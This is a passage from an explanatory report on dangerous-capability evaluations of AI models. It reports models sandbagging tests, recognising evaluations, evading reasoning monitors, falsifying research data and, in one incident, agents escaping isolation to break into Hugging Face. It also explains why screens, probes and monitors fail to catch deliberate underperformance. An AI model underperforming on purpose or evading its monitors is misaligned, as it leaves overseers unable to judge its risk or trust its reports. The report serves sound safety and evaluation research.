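METR's guidelines set a comparable minimum. In an example protocol for testing whether models can cause harm autonomously, METR (2024) also asks testers to consider whether another team could quickly and predictably improve the model's score. It recommends a computing budget of at least twice what a person would be paid to do the task. For an eight-hour task at $100 an hour, that would be at least $1,600 per attempt. By comparison, the average attempt in AISI's tests with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10.

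Outside testers often can't meet such standards. Charnock and colleagues point out that testers who can use only the commercial version of a model may mistake its safeguards for a lack of ability, and that limits on use may prevent them from running enough tests. METR based its finding that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed low risk partly on OpenAI's statements about elicitation and the model's expected capabilities.

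### Calculating the alert threshold

If a developer can't close the gap in its screen, it can allow for it with a lower alert threshold. Let T be the score that marks the capability threshold under thorough elicitation, and G the largest amount by which the screen may understate a model's ability. The alert threshold should then be

A = T − G

If the capability threshold is 70 and the screen may understate capability by up to 20, the alert threshold must be 50. A model with a true capability of 70 scores at least 50 on the screen, so it goes on to the in-depth evaluation. An alert threshold of 55 would clear a model with a true capability of 71 that scored 51.

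Subtracting a further 12 points for six months' progress, as in the earlier example based on Google's framework, would put the alert at 38.

Lowering the alert threshold to 50 causes no false alarms if the screen understates every model by exactly 20 points, because only models truly at 70 or above then score 50 or more. False alarms arise because the shortfall varies between models. Suppose 1,000 models have true capabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the shortfall for each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20 points. The 300 models above 70 are dangerous.

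| Alert threshold | Models that get the in-depth evaluation | Dangerous models missed by the screen | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| 60 | 300 | 25 | 25 |
| 50 | 400 | 0 | 100 |

If an in-depth evaluation costs $1 million, lowering the alert from 70 to 60 costs about $1.3 million for each extra dangerous model caught, and lowering it from 60 to 50 costs $4 million for each. If the shortfall could be as large as 40 points, the alert would have to be at 30, and the screen would flag 200 harmless models. The cost would be higher for a developer with many models just below the threshold.

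A developer can reduce false alarms by making the shortfall more uniform. The Frontier Model Forum recommends using the same prompting techniques for all the models in a comparison. But AISI warns that elicitation methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks, so using the same techniques makes a comparison more consistent but doesn't guarantee that each model shows the same share of its ability.

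### The cost of measuring the gap

To find G, a developer has to run both the screen and thorough elicitation on the same models, which is the work the screen was meant to save. If it measures G only on flagged models, the result tends to be too low. With an alert threshold of 60, for example, a model with a true capability of 75 and a shortfall of 20 scores 55, so it isn't flagged and the developer never discovers its shortfall. Even thorough elicitation measures the gap only up to the best method the testers have tried.

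Developers can spread this cost by measuring the gap on only a sample of models. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers run expensive studies outside their regular schedule to check the results of cheaper tests. METR has said it would like cheaper versions of its evaluations whose relation to the full ones is approximately known, and AISI is trying to forecast results at high token budgets from cheaper runs.

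Forecasting is difficult when the score at a small token budget is close to zero. In an illustration from AISI, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If each doubling of the budget added the same amount, it would add about 5.4 percentage points. Halving the budget to 1 million tokens would then put the success rate slightly below zero, which is impossible. The real curve must therefore be flatter at the bottom, and a developer that tested only budgets up to 1 million tokens might see no sign of the later rise.

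Some kinds of elicitation are cheap enough to include in the screen. At AISI's average of $10 an attempt, running 71 hacking challenges five times each would cost about $3,550, compared with $20,000 for the screen in the previous section's example. A developer that can afford a larger token budget has little reason to use a small one and then guess how much better the model would have done with more. Expert prompting, fine-tuning and human trials are much harder to include at that stage.

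### Whether an old gap fits a new model

A developer could avoid most of this work if the gap measured on earlier models also held for new ones. METR's 2024 experiment gives some support for this, since further tooling added only 8 points to a model that OpenAI had already trained well. The forum discussion *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* includes an argument that the gap has shrunk or stayed about the same since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning now brings out abilities that testers once had to find themselves. On this view, developers can roughly bound the gap on messy real-world tasks by assuming a model could do as well on them as on the tasks it was trained on.

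That argument applies when testers give a model about the same computing budget as it had in training. A larger budget may still produce large gains, and those gains have grown. In METR's 2024 experiment, the GPT-4 agents stopped improving by 500,000 tokens. By 2026, models were still improving on AISI's hacking challenges at 50 million tokens, 100 times as many. Some of the difference is because METR's tasks were easier, but AISI also found larger gains in newer models on the same tasks. It reports that extra budget rarely made much difference to its cyber results before November 2025.

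McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models used fewer tokens on tasks they could solve in four of the six benchmarks analysed, which would tend to narrow the gap on those tasks. But newer models also solved harder tasks on all six, and a small token budget can hide that improvement. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving at larger budgets.

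AISI's figures allow a rough estimate of how quickly an old measurement becomes outdated. With 2.5 million tokens, the time horizon of leading models on its hacking challenges doubled about every 4.7 months. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens. If both rates hold, the ratio between the two horizons doubles about every

4.7 / 0.6 ≈ 7.8 months

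One recent model had a horizon of 40 minutes at the smaller budget and four hours at the larger, a sixfold gap. A developer that relied on this measurement would set its alert at 80 minutes for a threshold of eight hours. Eight months later, the gap would be about twelvefold, and a new model with a true horizon of eight hours would score only 40 minutes, too low to trigger the alert.

The trend won't continue on every test. AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of its longest narrow hacking tasks even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. A larger budget could add little to those scores. But the longest task would take a person only 12 hours, so the results don't show how large the gap is on harder work.

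A developer can therefore reasonably apply the gap measured on one model to a minor update that uses tools and computing time in the same way. For a new generation, it is better to treat the old gap as a minimum. The developer should measure the gap again on the first model that can use a new kind of tool or work productively for longer, because an alert threshold based on earlier models is most likely to be too high for that model.

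## When a model or its developer underperforms on purpose

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation, where the low score serves a purpose for either the developer or the model. It differs from under-elicitation, in which testers try to bring out a model's full ability but fall short.

### Who gains from a low score

A low score keeps a model in a low tier, which means fewer tests and lighter safeguards. With the invented costs used earlier, a dangerous model that stays below the screen's cut-off saves its developer $1 million in testing and about $10 million in safeguards and lost business. Carmakers have had a similar incentive, and in 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run their pollution controls fully only during those tests.

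There appears to be no public evidence of an AI developer training a model to fail a dangerous-capability test. But a developer could get a similar result by putting little effort into eliciting the model's capabilities. An outsider who sees only a low score can't tell whether it was caused by a tight budget, poor technique or intent.

Unlike its developer, a model doesn't save money when it is tested less. It would have a reason to score low only if a high score led to something that conflicted with a goal it was pursuing, such as further training to remove an ability. To act on that reason, the model would have to recognise the test, connect its score to the consequence, prioritise avoiding that consequence over answering well, and be able to lower its score. Researchers have good evidence that current models can recognise many tests and can lower their scores, but much less evidence that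 models will prioritise avoiding the consequence without encouragement.

Training can also cause hidden underperformance that nobody intended. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. A developer may try to remove dangerous knowledge but only suppress it, or may train a model not to refuse requests and get one that answers them poorly instead. In both cases the score is as misleading as it would be if the underperformance were deliberate.

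### Experiments that gave models a reason to fail

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes an early experiment from *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024). Researchers instructed a model to answer wrongly whenever the right answer might provide dangerous information. The model then gave wrong answers to questions it answered correctly under control instructions. This showed that a model could underperform selectively, but the researchers had told it to do so.

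In a 2024 experiment, Apollo Research gave a model an incentive to underperform instead of ordering it to. The researchers gave the model the goal of advancing human progress through mathematical research and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than 50% of the answers right. The model did worse with this warning than without it, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. However, the researchers had supplied both the goal and the warning that made high scores conflict with it.

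Newer models can still sandbag on request. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that test weapons-related knowledge. When OpenAI told Astra and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol to sandbag, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. In a screen with a 75% cut-off, the instruction would have changed the result from flagged to cleared. On a software-engineering benchmark, however, Sol did not sandbag even when told to.

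*Propensities Please* (2026) separates sandbagging from ordinary weakness by giving a model data-analysis questions either alone or with a note that presents them as part of a dangerous-capability test. According to the note, the model has already answered 10 questions correctly, and any model that answers more than 10 will go through training to remove the ability. If the model does worse with the note, testers can attribute the drop to the stated consequence. They may have no such comparison in a real evaluation, because a model that recognises the test could underperform whether or not the prompt mentions consequences. As *Propensities Please* points out, sandbagging is defined relative to a model's true capability, which testers may not know.

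### Whether models can tell a test from real use

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had 12 models classify records of conversations and coding sessions as tests or real use. The collection held 413 records of tests and 333 of real use. They measured performance with AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). Among each of the three companies' models, the newest scored highest.

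An earlier study by Needham and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. Li and colleagues report that the study's best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of models working as agents. Models also recognise many standard benchmarks. Three leading models in Li and colleagues' own study answered "test" more than 83% of the time on average on a selection of these benchmarks.

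These results probably overstate how often a model notices a test unprompted, because the researchers asked directly and showed the model the whole transcript. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit, if the models answered honestly. The models' honesty is hard to check, since a model could also deliberately underperform on a test of whether it recognises tests.

Researchers can examine a model's internal activity with a simple classifier called a linear probe instead of asking the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained such probes on six models, and in each one a probe separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. So the information was present, but a probe can't show whether a model used it to adjust its performance.

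Some models also mention in their written reasoning that they may be in a test. When Apollo tested GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage, the model did this in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of samples at the high setting. In OpenAI's simulations based on its employees' real coding tasks, Astra's rate was only 9.6%. These percentages may undercount test awareness, since Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 does not always put it into words.

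A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily score low. It may cheat to score higher, and developers mostly reward models in training for solving tasks, which pushes scores up. But that training can also produce reasoning that makes results harder to interpret. OpenAI observed elaborate reasoning about grading and oversight in a model trained with a focus on capabilities, including in a sandbagging test that gave the model no goal. It found it hard to establish even whether the model thought it was being tested.

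### What evaluators have found in current models

Apollo Research tests many leading models before release and summarises the results in *Scheming research*. In April 2025, it found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini sometimes sandbagged when this furthered their goals. In September, it found evidence of sandbagging in a snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, along with strong awareness of being tested. By March 2026, it reported low rates of sandbagging in GPT-5.4, similar to those in the previous two OpenAI models.

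*Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, sometimes sandbagged to avoid losing capabilities that would help it achieve a long-term goal. The model behaved deceptively less often than o3, and how often it did so depended significantly on the goals in its instructions. Its sandbagging falls between obedience and spontaneous sandbagging, because the model worked out for itself that a low score would help, but in a scenario built to make a low score useful.

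Anthropic has looked for sandbagging in its own dangerous-capability tests. *Sandbagging*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a review of 1,000 transcripts, 597 from biology tests on a version trained to be helpful without refusing and 403 from other tests on the final model. Another Claude model graded each transcript from 0 to 10 for signs such as refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness. Some of these signs could appear without sandbagging, since a model may refuse or be unhelpful for other reasons. The grader could also have missed deliberate mistakes that looked genuine.

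Anthropic later monitored Claude Opus 5 in internal use and found no sandbagging. This evidence is about everyday work, where a low score would not usually affect the model's tier.

Outside evaluators have become less willing to be reassured by good behaviour in tests. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra and saw little misbehaviour, but it concluded that this was not substantial evidence either way because the time was short and the model often recognised tests. Earlier, in February 2026, it declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra sandbags on safety-related tasks it doesn't like. This is one employee's concern about safety work, not about tests of dangerous capabilities.

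The published evidence shows that models can sandbag, and that some do when a scenario gives them a reason to. It includes no confirmed case where unprompted sandbagging put a model in the wrong risk tier.

### Why screens are more exposed

Most screens consist of standard benchmarks, which models often recognise as tests. Screens are also short and automated, so often nobody reads the answers, and a low score raises no suspicion because screens are meant to find weak models. Models may recognise an in-depth evaluation just as easily, since they identified tests of agents particularly well in Needham and colleagues' study. But testers running an in-depth evaluation can respond to a poor result. For example, an expert who sees a model solve a hard problem and then fail an easy one can ask about it, change the task or fine-tune the model.

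Sandbagging also defeats the safety margin that protects a screen against under-elicitation. Lowering the alert threshold from 70 to 50 catches a model that scores 60 because it lacks the right tools, but a model or developer trying to stay below the threshold could then aim for 49. In the earlier formula, A = T − G, the shortfall G then depends on the alert threshold A, so no fixed margin is large enough.

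A developer can make a screen more robust by including general benchmarks, as METR's template does. A company that wanted a low score on them would have to publish a result that made its model look worse to customers, or hide a better one. A model that wanted a low score would have to underperform across a wide range of ordinary tasks, many of which developers also observe in training and use. General benchmarks help only while their limits are strict enough to flag capable models. Including training compute in the screen gives further protection, because the model's answers cannot change it.

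### Why the mistake lasts

If a model gets into the low tier by sandbagging, the developer skips the tests most likely to expose the sandbagging, such as fine-tuning the model on the dangerous task or having an expert spend days testing it. Under the EU's code, the provider may not have to bring in independent evaluators either.

Repeating the screen is also less likely to correct the mistake when a model underperforms on purpose. Suppose two models score 60, and the developer retests them six months later with better tools. The first scored 60 only because it lacked those tools, so it now scores 72 and goes on to in-depth evaluation. The second was sandbagging, so it can still score 60 with the same tools, which looks to the developer like confirmation that the model is weak.

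### How well detection works

Taylor and colleagues, a group led by the UK's AI Security Institute, tested the detection of sandbagging with a game between two teams. The red team prepared five models and trained two of them to sandbag. The blue team had to identify those two without knowing how many there were. It spent up to 160 person-hours using transcripts, prompts and probes, and then up to 80 more in which it could also train the models. The table shows the blue team's estimate of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

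| Model | What it was | Before training was allowed | After training was allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, with odd writing habits | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless, a weak model made to look larger | 95% | 95% |

To classify a model correctly, the team had to assign at least a 90% probability of sandbagging to a sandbagging model and at most 50% to a harmless one. It got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. The percentages may exaggerate how sure the team was, because the rules rewarded confident answers. But after the first phase, the team wrote that Cedar was the only model it would be confident deploying. A developer that followed this advice would have cleared Cedar, which was sandbagging, and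 sent three harmless models for more testing.

Reading transcripts had worked better in a practice round with simpler models, where it exposed one of two sandbagging models and produced no false alarms. In the main game, Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a weaker model, and the harmless models' odd habits looked suspicious. Changing the prompts was no more reliable, because some harmless models improved as much as Cedar did. Probes for deception gave high readings on Cedar across many tasks, but they also reacted to harmless writing habits and failed on Oak. The blue team didn't trust the probes enough to act on them.

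The most effective method was to fine-tune a model on a single correct answer from the test, which fully restored Cedar's performance. Taylor and colleagues later found that it would have raised Oak's score on the hacking tasks by about 35 points, but the blue team had run out of time to try it. The method also produced false alarms. Baobab, which was harmless, gained 10 points on a science test.

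Such false alarms matter less for choosing a tier than for proving that a model is sandbagging. If one example raises a harmless model's score by 10 points, an attacker who can fine-tune the model could probably get the same improvement, so the higher score is the better guide to risk. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove any sandbagging, without waiting for a reliable way to detect it. They warn that models trained to sandbag may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag because of their own goals. The training also had to use the right task, since fine-tuning on other tasks didn't work against selective sandbagging. Training the models not to refuse raised neither sandbagging model's score, so a developer can't assume that a version without refusals will show the model's full ability.

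Taylor and colleagues had only one blue team and a few models, so they couldn't estimate how often any method would succeed in general. The blue team also had up to 48 person-hours for each model, far more than a quick screen allows.

*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) examines a method that needs fewer resources, borrowed from psychologists' tests for feigned impairment. Someone who knows none of the answers to 100 questions with four options each should get about 25 right. The chance of getting 16 or fewer by guessing is about 2%, so a score that low suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. But in the paper's experiments, small models prompted to underperform tended to favour answers in certain positions rather than systematically avoid the correct ones. The method also can't detect a partial drop like the one on WMDP, where the reduced score of 68.9% was still far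 above chance.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning had seemed more promising. In 2025, Taylor and colleagues thought basic monitoring would probably catch sandbagging by the models of the time. In OpenAI's 2026 test on WMDP, a monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's sandbagging, even when OpenAI had told the model to hide it. The monitor caught only about a tenth of GPT-6 Astra's sandbagging when Astra was given the same instruction. OpenAI saw no such concealment on WMDP when it merely told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning, so the test again measured the model's ability to hide sandbagging rather than its tendency to. But OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging if Astra attempted it.

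Probes don't yet reliably detect deliberate underperformance. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reviews research on probes and reports that their performance varies from model to model and that they generalise poorly across kinds of deception.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in practice than in the auditing game, where two of the five models were sandbagging. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models sandbag, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the others. It would flag nine sandbagging models and 99 others, so about 92% of its alarms would be false. A developer could still use such a detector to decide which models get an in-depth evaluation, but not to conclude that a particular model was sandbagging.

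### Whether sandbagging is too rare to matter

Summerfield and colleagues, who also work at the AI Security Institute, compare research on scheming by AI models with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers relied on anecdotes, used few control conditions and read human traits into the animals' behaviour. Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in the AI research. They also distinguish a model's capability to do something from its propensity to do it. An experiment that instructs a model to fail can show only that the model is capable of failing on purpose. They don't dismiss the risk, but they ask for clearer theories and better controls.

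A sceptic can reasonably argue that ordinary under-elicitation explains most low scores. Testers have repeatedly raised scores by giving models more tokens or better tools, and nobody has confirmed a case of unprompted sandbagging that changed a model's tier. A developer that treats every low score as possible deception would waste effort that could go into better elicitation.

A screen has to work in rare cases too, because a single missed model could do enormous harm. Suppose one in 100 dangerous models sandbags successfully and the screen catches 90% of the rest. It would miss about 11 of the 100, only one of them because of sandbagging. If better elicitation raised the detection rate for the others to 99%, the screen would miss about two, one of them because of sandbagging. Fixing under-elicitation first makes sense, but it leaves the sandbagging model undetected. If more than 4% of dangerous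 models sandbagged successfully, the screen could not reach the 96% sensitivity that the earlier example required for a loss of $200 million per miss.

Short tests also provide little evidence that a behaviour is absent. In one of Apollo's scenarios, GPT-6 Astra falsified research data in 17 of 10,000 runs. At that rate, a test of 100 runs would have an 84% chance of finding no falsification. This was sabotage, not sandbagging on a capability test, but a short test could miss rare sandbagging in the same way.

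A model could sandbag on every dangerous-capability test if it responds to something the tests have in common. Running more of the same tests would not average out the resulting error. To rely on a screen for such a model, a developer needs evidence that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, such as its training compute or its score after fine-tuning on correct answers.

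## What developers do while the tier is uncertain

Testing often ends without showing which side of a capability threshold a model is on, and the developer still has to choose safeguards. An uncertain model stays in the low tier if the developer requires proof that it is dangerous before applying strong safeguards, but goes into the high tier if the developer requires proof that it is below the threshold before allowing weaker ones.

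### The cannot-rule-out rule

Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic could keep a model under the ordinary ASL-2 safeguards after a comprehensive assessment only if it made a case that the model was far enough below every capability threshold. Besides meeting the elicitation standard, it had to identify the most likely ways of causing harm with the model and check that low scores reflected a lack of skill rather than a badly designed test. If Anthropic couldn't make this case, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold."

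It would then take two steps:

1. Put the model under the ASL-3 safeguards against misuse and theft.
2. Carry out a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model was far enough below the next set of thresholds, so that it didn't need ASL-4.

The follow-up matters because failing to rule out one threshold doesn't show that a model is below the next. Without the follow-up, a model past both thresholds could get safeguards designed for the first. Together, the steps place a model in the lowest tier whose upper limit the testers can show it hasn't reached.

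If the ASL-3 safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic could use interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or switching to a weaker model for some subjects. If those weren't possible, it would withdraw the model from use. Where the danger was theft, it would delete the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anthropic expected these last resorts to be rare. But it warned that there might be a substantial period when it could neither show that a model was close to a threshold nor rule out that the model had reached it.

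The rule breaks the circle in the earlier example, where a model with a true capability of 80 scores 60 on a shallow test and the threshold is 70. Let S be the score, G the largest amount by which the test may understate capability, and T the threshold. The developer can rule out the threshold only if

S + G < T

Here S + G is 60 + 20 = 80, so the model goes into the high tier regardless of where it started. An alert threshold uses the same arithmetic, but reaching it may lead only to more testing. Under the cannot-rule-out rule, developers also apply the safeguards while testing continues.

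Under the rule, a developer that wants the low tier also has to test more thoroughly, whereas before it could get there by testing less. Suppose another model has a true capability of 60 and scores 55 on the shallow test. Adding the 20 points by which that test may understate capability gives 75, so this harmless model goes into the high tier too. A deep test that understates capability by at most 2 points would give it a score between 58 and 60, and the developer could then rule out that the model reaches the threshold.

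This works only if the developer's estimate of G is honest and roughly right. A developer that believed its shallow test fell short by no more than 5 points would add 5 to 60, get 65, and clear the dangerous model. Anthropic's rule was also limited to models that the preliminary assessment found "notably more capable".

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 to a model in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. In the system card, Anthropic reported results for Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released with it.

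| Test | Anthropic's limits | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial: score with the model divided by score without it | Up to 2.8 acceptable, 5 or more a significant added risk | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| First virology task | Below 50% rules out the danger, above 80% indicates it | 55% | 83% |
| Second virology task | Same | 63.5% | 72% |
| Weapons knowledge: questions answered better than experts | More than 80% of 33 questions | 17 | 17 |

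In the planning trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, and people who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. The ratio of 2.53 was below Anthropic's limit of 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. Because the groups were so small, each average had a margin of 13 percentage points either way. If the true average without the model had been 22%, for example, the ratio would have been about 2.9.

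The other evidence was mixed. Biosecurity specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon but still made critical errors that would have defeated many attackers. On tests related to ASL-4, it did about as well as the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, and experts thought it unlikely to help specialists much in developing new threats. Anthropic therefore ruled out ASL-4 and released Opus 4 under ASL-3. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, described the concern as a novice terrorist making a far more destructive weapon than he otherwise could.

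Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* confirms that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the higher tier. Anthropic said it would continue testing and might remove the protections if the model proved below the threshold. The protections included more than 100 security controls to prevent theft, as well as classifiers, which are separate programs that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones.

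Anthropic treated Sonnet 4 less cautiously. The model's scores on both virology tasks were in the middle range, where Anthropic's own scheme called for more evaluation. The planning trial was somewhat reassuring, but it used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that Anthropic thought was probably less capable. Anthropic planned further analysis, didn't expect it to change the result, and kept the model in ASL-2. That may well have been correct, since Deloitte's specialists also found Sonnet 4 clearly weaker than Opus 4. But a stricter reading of "rule out" would have put both models in the higher tier.

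### ChatGPT agent

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The *ChatGPT Agent* system card says the company decided to treat the agent as High in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without the extra safeguards.

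OpenAI based the decision on accumulated progress. Its previous models were already close to the High threshold, and it reasoned that several increases that each looked minor could together take a model past it. A developer that compared each model only with its predecessor could miss the crossing.

ChatGPT agent's test results were mixed. It scored higher than earlier models at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, but below the 42% median for scientists with doctorates. It correctly answered four of 10 very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature, while o3 averaged 1.5. Seven experts who each tested it for three to five hours saw substantial potential for it to help people with laboratory experience, but they also found wrong details that could set a semi-experienced attacker back by months.

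Some of the low scores were hard to interpret. While the outside testing group SecureBio was running two sets of questions, the agent apparently changed and began answering after a few seconds of reasoning instead of searching at length, and its scores fell below o3's. A developer trying to rule out a threshold could not rely on those scores, though one that needed proof of danger might have counted them in the model's favour.

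In *Risky Business*, NTI, an organization that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision as a model for other developers. OpenAI made the same choice for its next major model a month later. OpenAI's *GPT-5* reports that the company again treated the model as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, without definitive evidence.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

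OpenAI applied the same reasoning to its top tier in August 2026. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, High at most.

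On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before. It cited expert judgement and internal evaluations from the previous few days, which showed large advances in programming and cybersecurity, but the announcement gave no scores.

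Before it had a firmer answer, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limited access to networks and tools. It also began monitoring Astra for dangerous actions wherever the model worked as an agent, including in training and evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that OpenAI had voluntarily told the White House about the delay. Axios suggested that this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk.

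On 18 August, OpenAI said that some training and evaluation of Astra met the new requirements but that a significant number of jobs remained paused. It was moving safety and alignment work to the secure environments first. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was also on hold until 28 August.

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench was weak evidence by itself, because the model might have seen some of the flaws in training. OpenAI had therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, and Astra did much better than Sol on it. Astra also found and used two unreported flaws during the test. In separate work led by experts, it found unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and a well-protected operating system and turned them into working attacks.

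OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. It said Astra was much harder than Sol to talk into giving forbidden help, refusing 91.5% of requests in tests of such attempts, compared with 59% for Sol. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI also monitored all customer use in which Astra worked with tools. But it acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that, when testers told it to, Astra could sometimes evade its monitors on sabotage tasks or when sandbagging. Monitoring, one of the safeguards that justified the release, had therefore become less dependable for Astra, the model that most needed it.

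OpenAI took 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to a confirmed tier in cybersecurity. Anthropic had no comparable answer on biology for Claude Opus 4 after nine months. The difference probably has much to do with the subject. A tester can see whether a cyberattack works and repeat it safely on an isolated machine. Nobody can ethically test whether a model helps a novice make a real biological weapon, and even tests with harmless substitutes take months in a laboratory. The precautionary tier can therefore be brief in cybersecurity but last for several generations of models in biology.

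### Choosing safeguards before the tests are done

A model can cause harm without being released. A thief could steal the weights during training, and a model working as an agent could do damage inside the company. The developer has to choose protections against both before testing ends, and sometimes before the finished model exists.

OpenAI's framework requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for models at the High level. At the Critical level, it also requires them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. But OpenAI can confirm that a model is Critical only after developing it far enough to test. If it waited for confirmation, part of the model's development would already have happened without the required safeguards. Astra had been through much of its training by 7 August.

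In-depth evaluation adds to the danger because testers remove the model's refusals, give it better tools and let it work for longer. These changes make the test more informative, but they also allow a capable model to do more damage.

During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other and that about 700 had joined the attack. Astra was not involved.

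OpenAI concluded from its own tests that the safeguards it used for customers at the time would have prevented the break-in. Before the break-in, it had focused its monitoring on internal use of its leading models and on their main training runs, and had not covered every run that used tools. Afterwards, OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It also stopped its leading models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research systems, then decided job by job what could safely resume.

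OpenAI now requires monitoring in all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Because the requirement is based on an older model that OpenAI understands better, OpenAI needs a rough idea of a new model's ability but doesn't have to settle its tier before applying these protections. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it covers.

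A developer can also choose protections from a forecast, using the same margins for under-elicitation and expected progress that lower an alert threshold. Suppose an unfinished model scores 48, the test may understate its capability by 10 points, and the model may gain 3 points a week in the four weeks before the next results. Its capability could reach 70 by then, so if the threshold is 70, the high-tier protections should begin immediately.

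Anthropic's 2025 policy used a simpler comparison. Once a model required ASL-3 security, Anthropic would monitor later models during pretraining. If a later model became at least as capable as the first, measured in effective compute, Anthropic would pause its training until the stronger security was in place. The comparison was less useful for the first model to cross a threshold, because there was no earlier model to compare it with.

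### When precaution puts too many models in the high tier

A rule that gives every uncertain model strong safeguards will give them to some harmless models. If the developer in the earlier example with 1,000 models had only its screen, it would put the 100 harmless models that the screen flagged in the high tier, along with the 300 dangerous ones. If the shortfall could be up to 40 points instead of 20, it would put 200 harmless models there.

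These precautions can inconvenience users. Anthropic acknowledged in May 2025 that its new classifiers might occasionally block legitimate requests. OpenAI warned that its checks on Astra could slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and long tasks with no obvious connection to hacking.

Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how likely the model is to be dangerous. Let p be the probability that it is above the threshold, K the cost of placing a harmless model in the high tier, and L the average loss from placing a dangerous one in the low tier. If the safeguards prevent that loss, the high tier is the better choice when

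p > K / (K + L)

With the invented figures used earlier, K is $10 million and L is $200 million, so the high tier is better whenever p is above about 4.8%. If the safeguards prevented only half the loss, the threshold would be about 9%. If a miss cost only $20 million on average and the safeguards were fully effective, the threshold would be 33%. Precaution is therefore easier to justify for weapons that could kill thousands of people than for smaller harms. The calculation also makes "cannot rule out" more definite by giving the largest remaining chance of danger the developer should accept. Neither company gave such a figure for its decisions.

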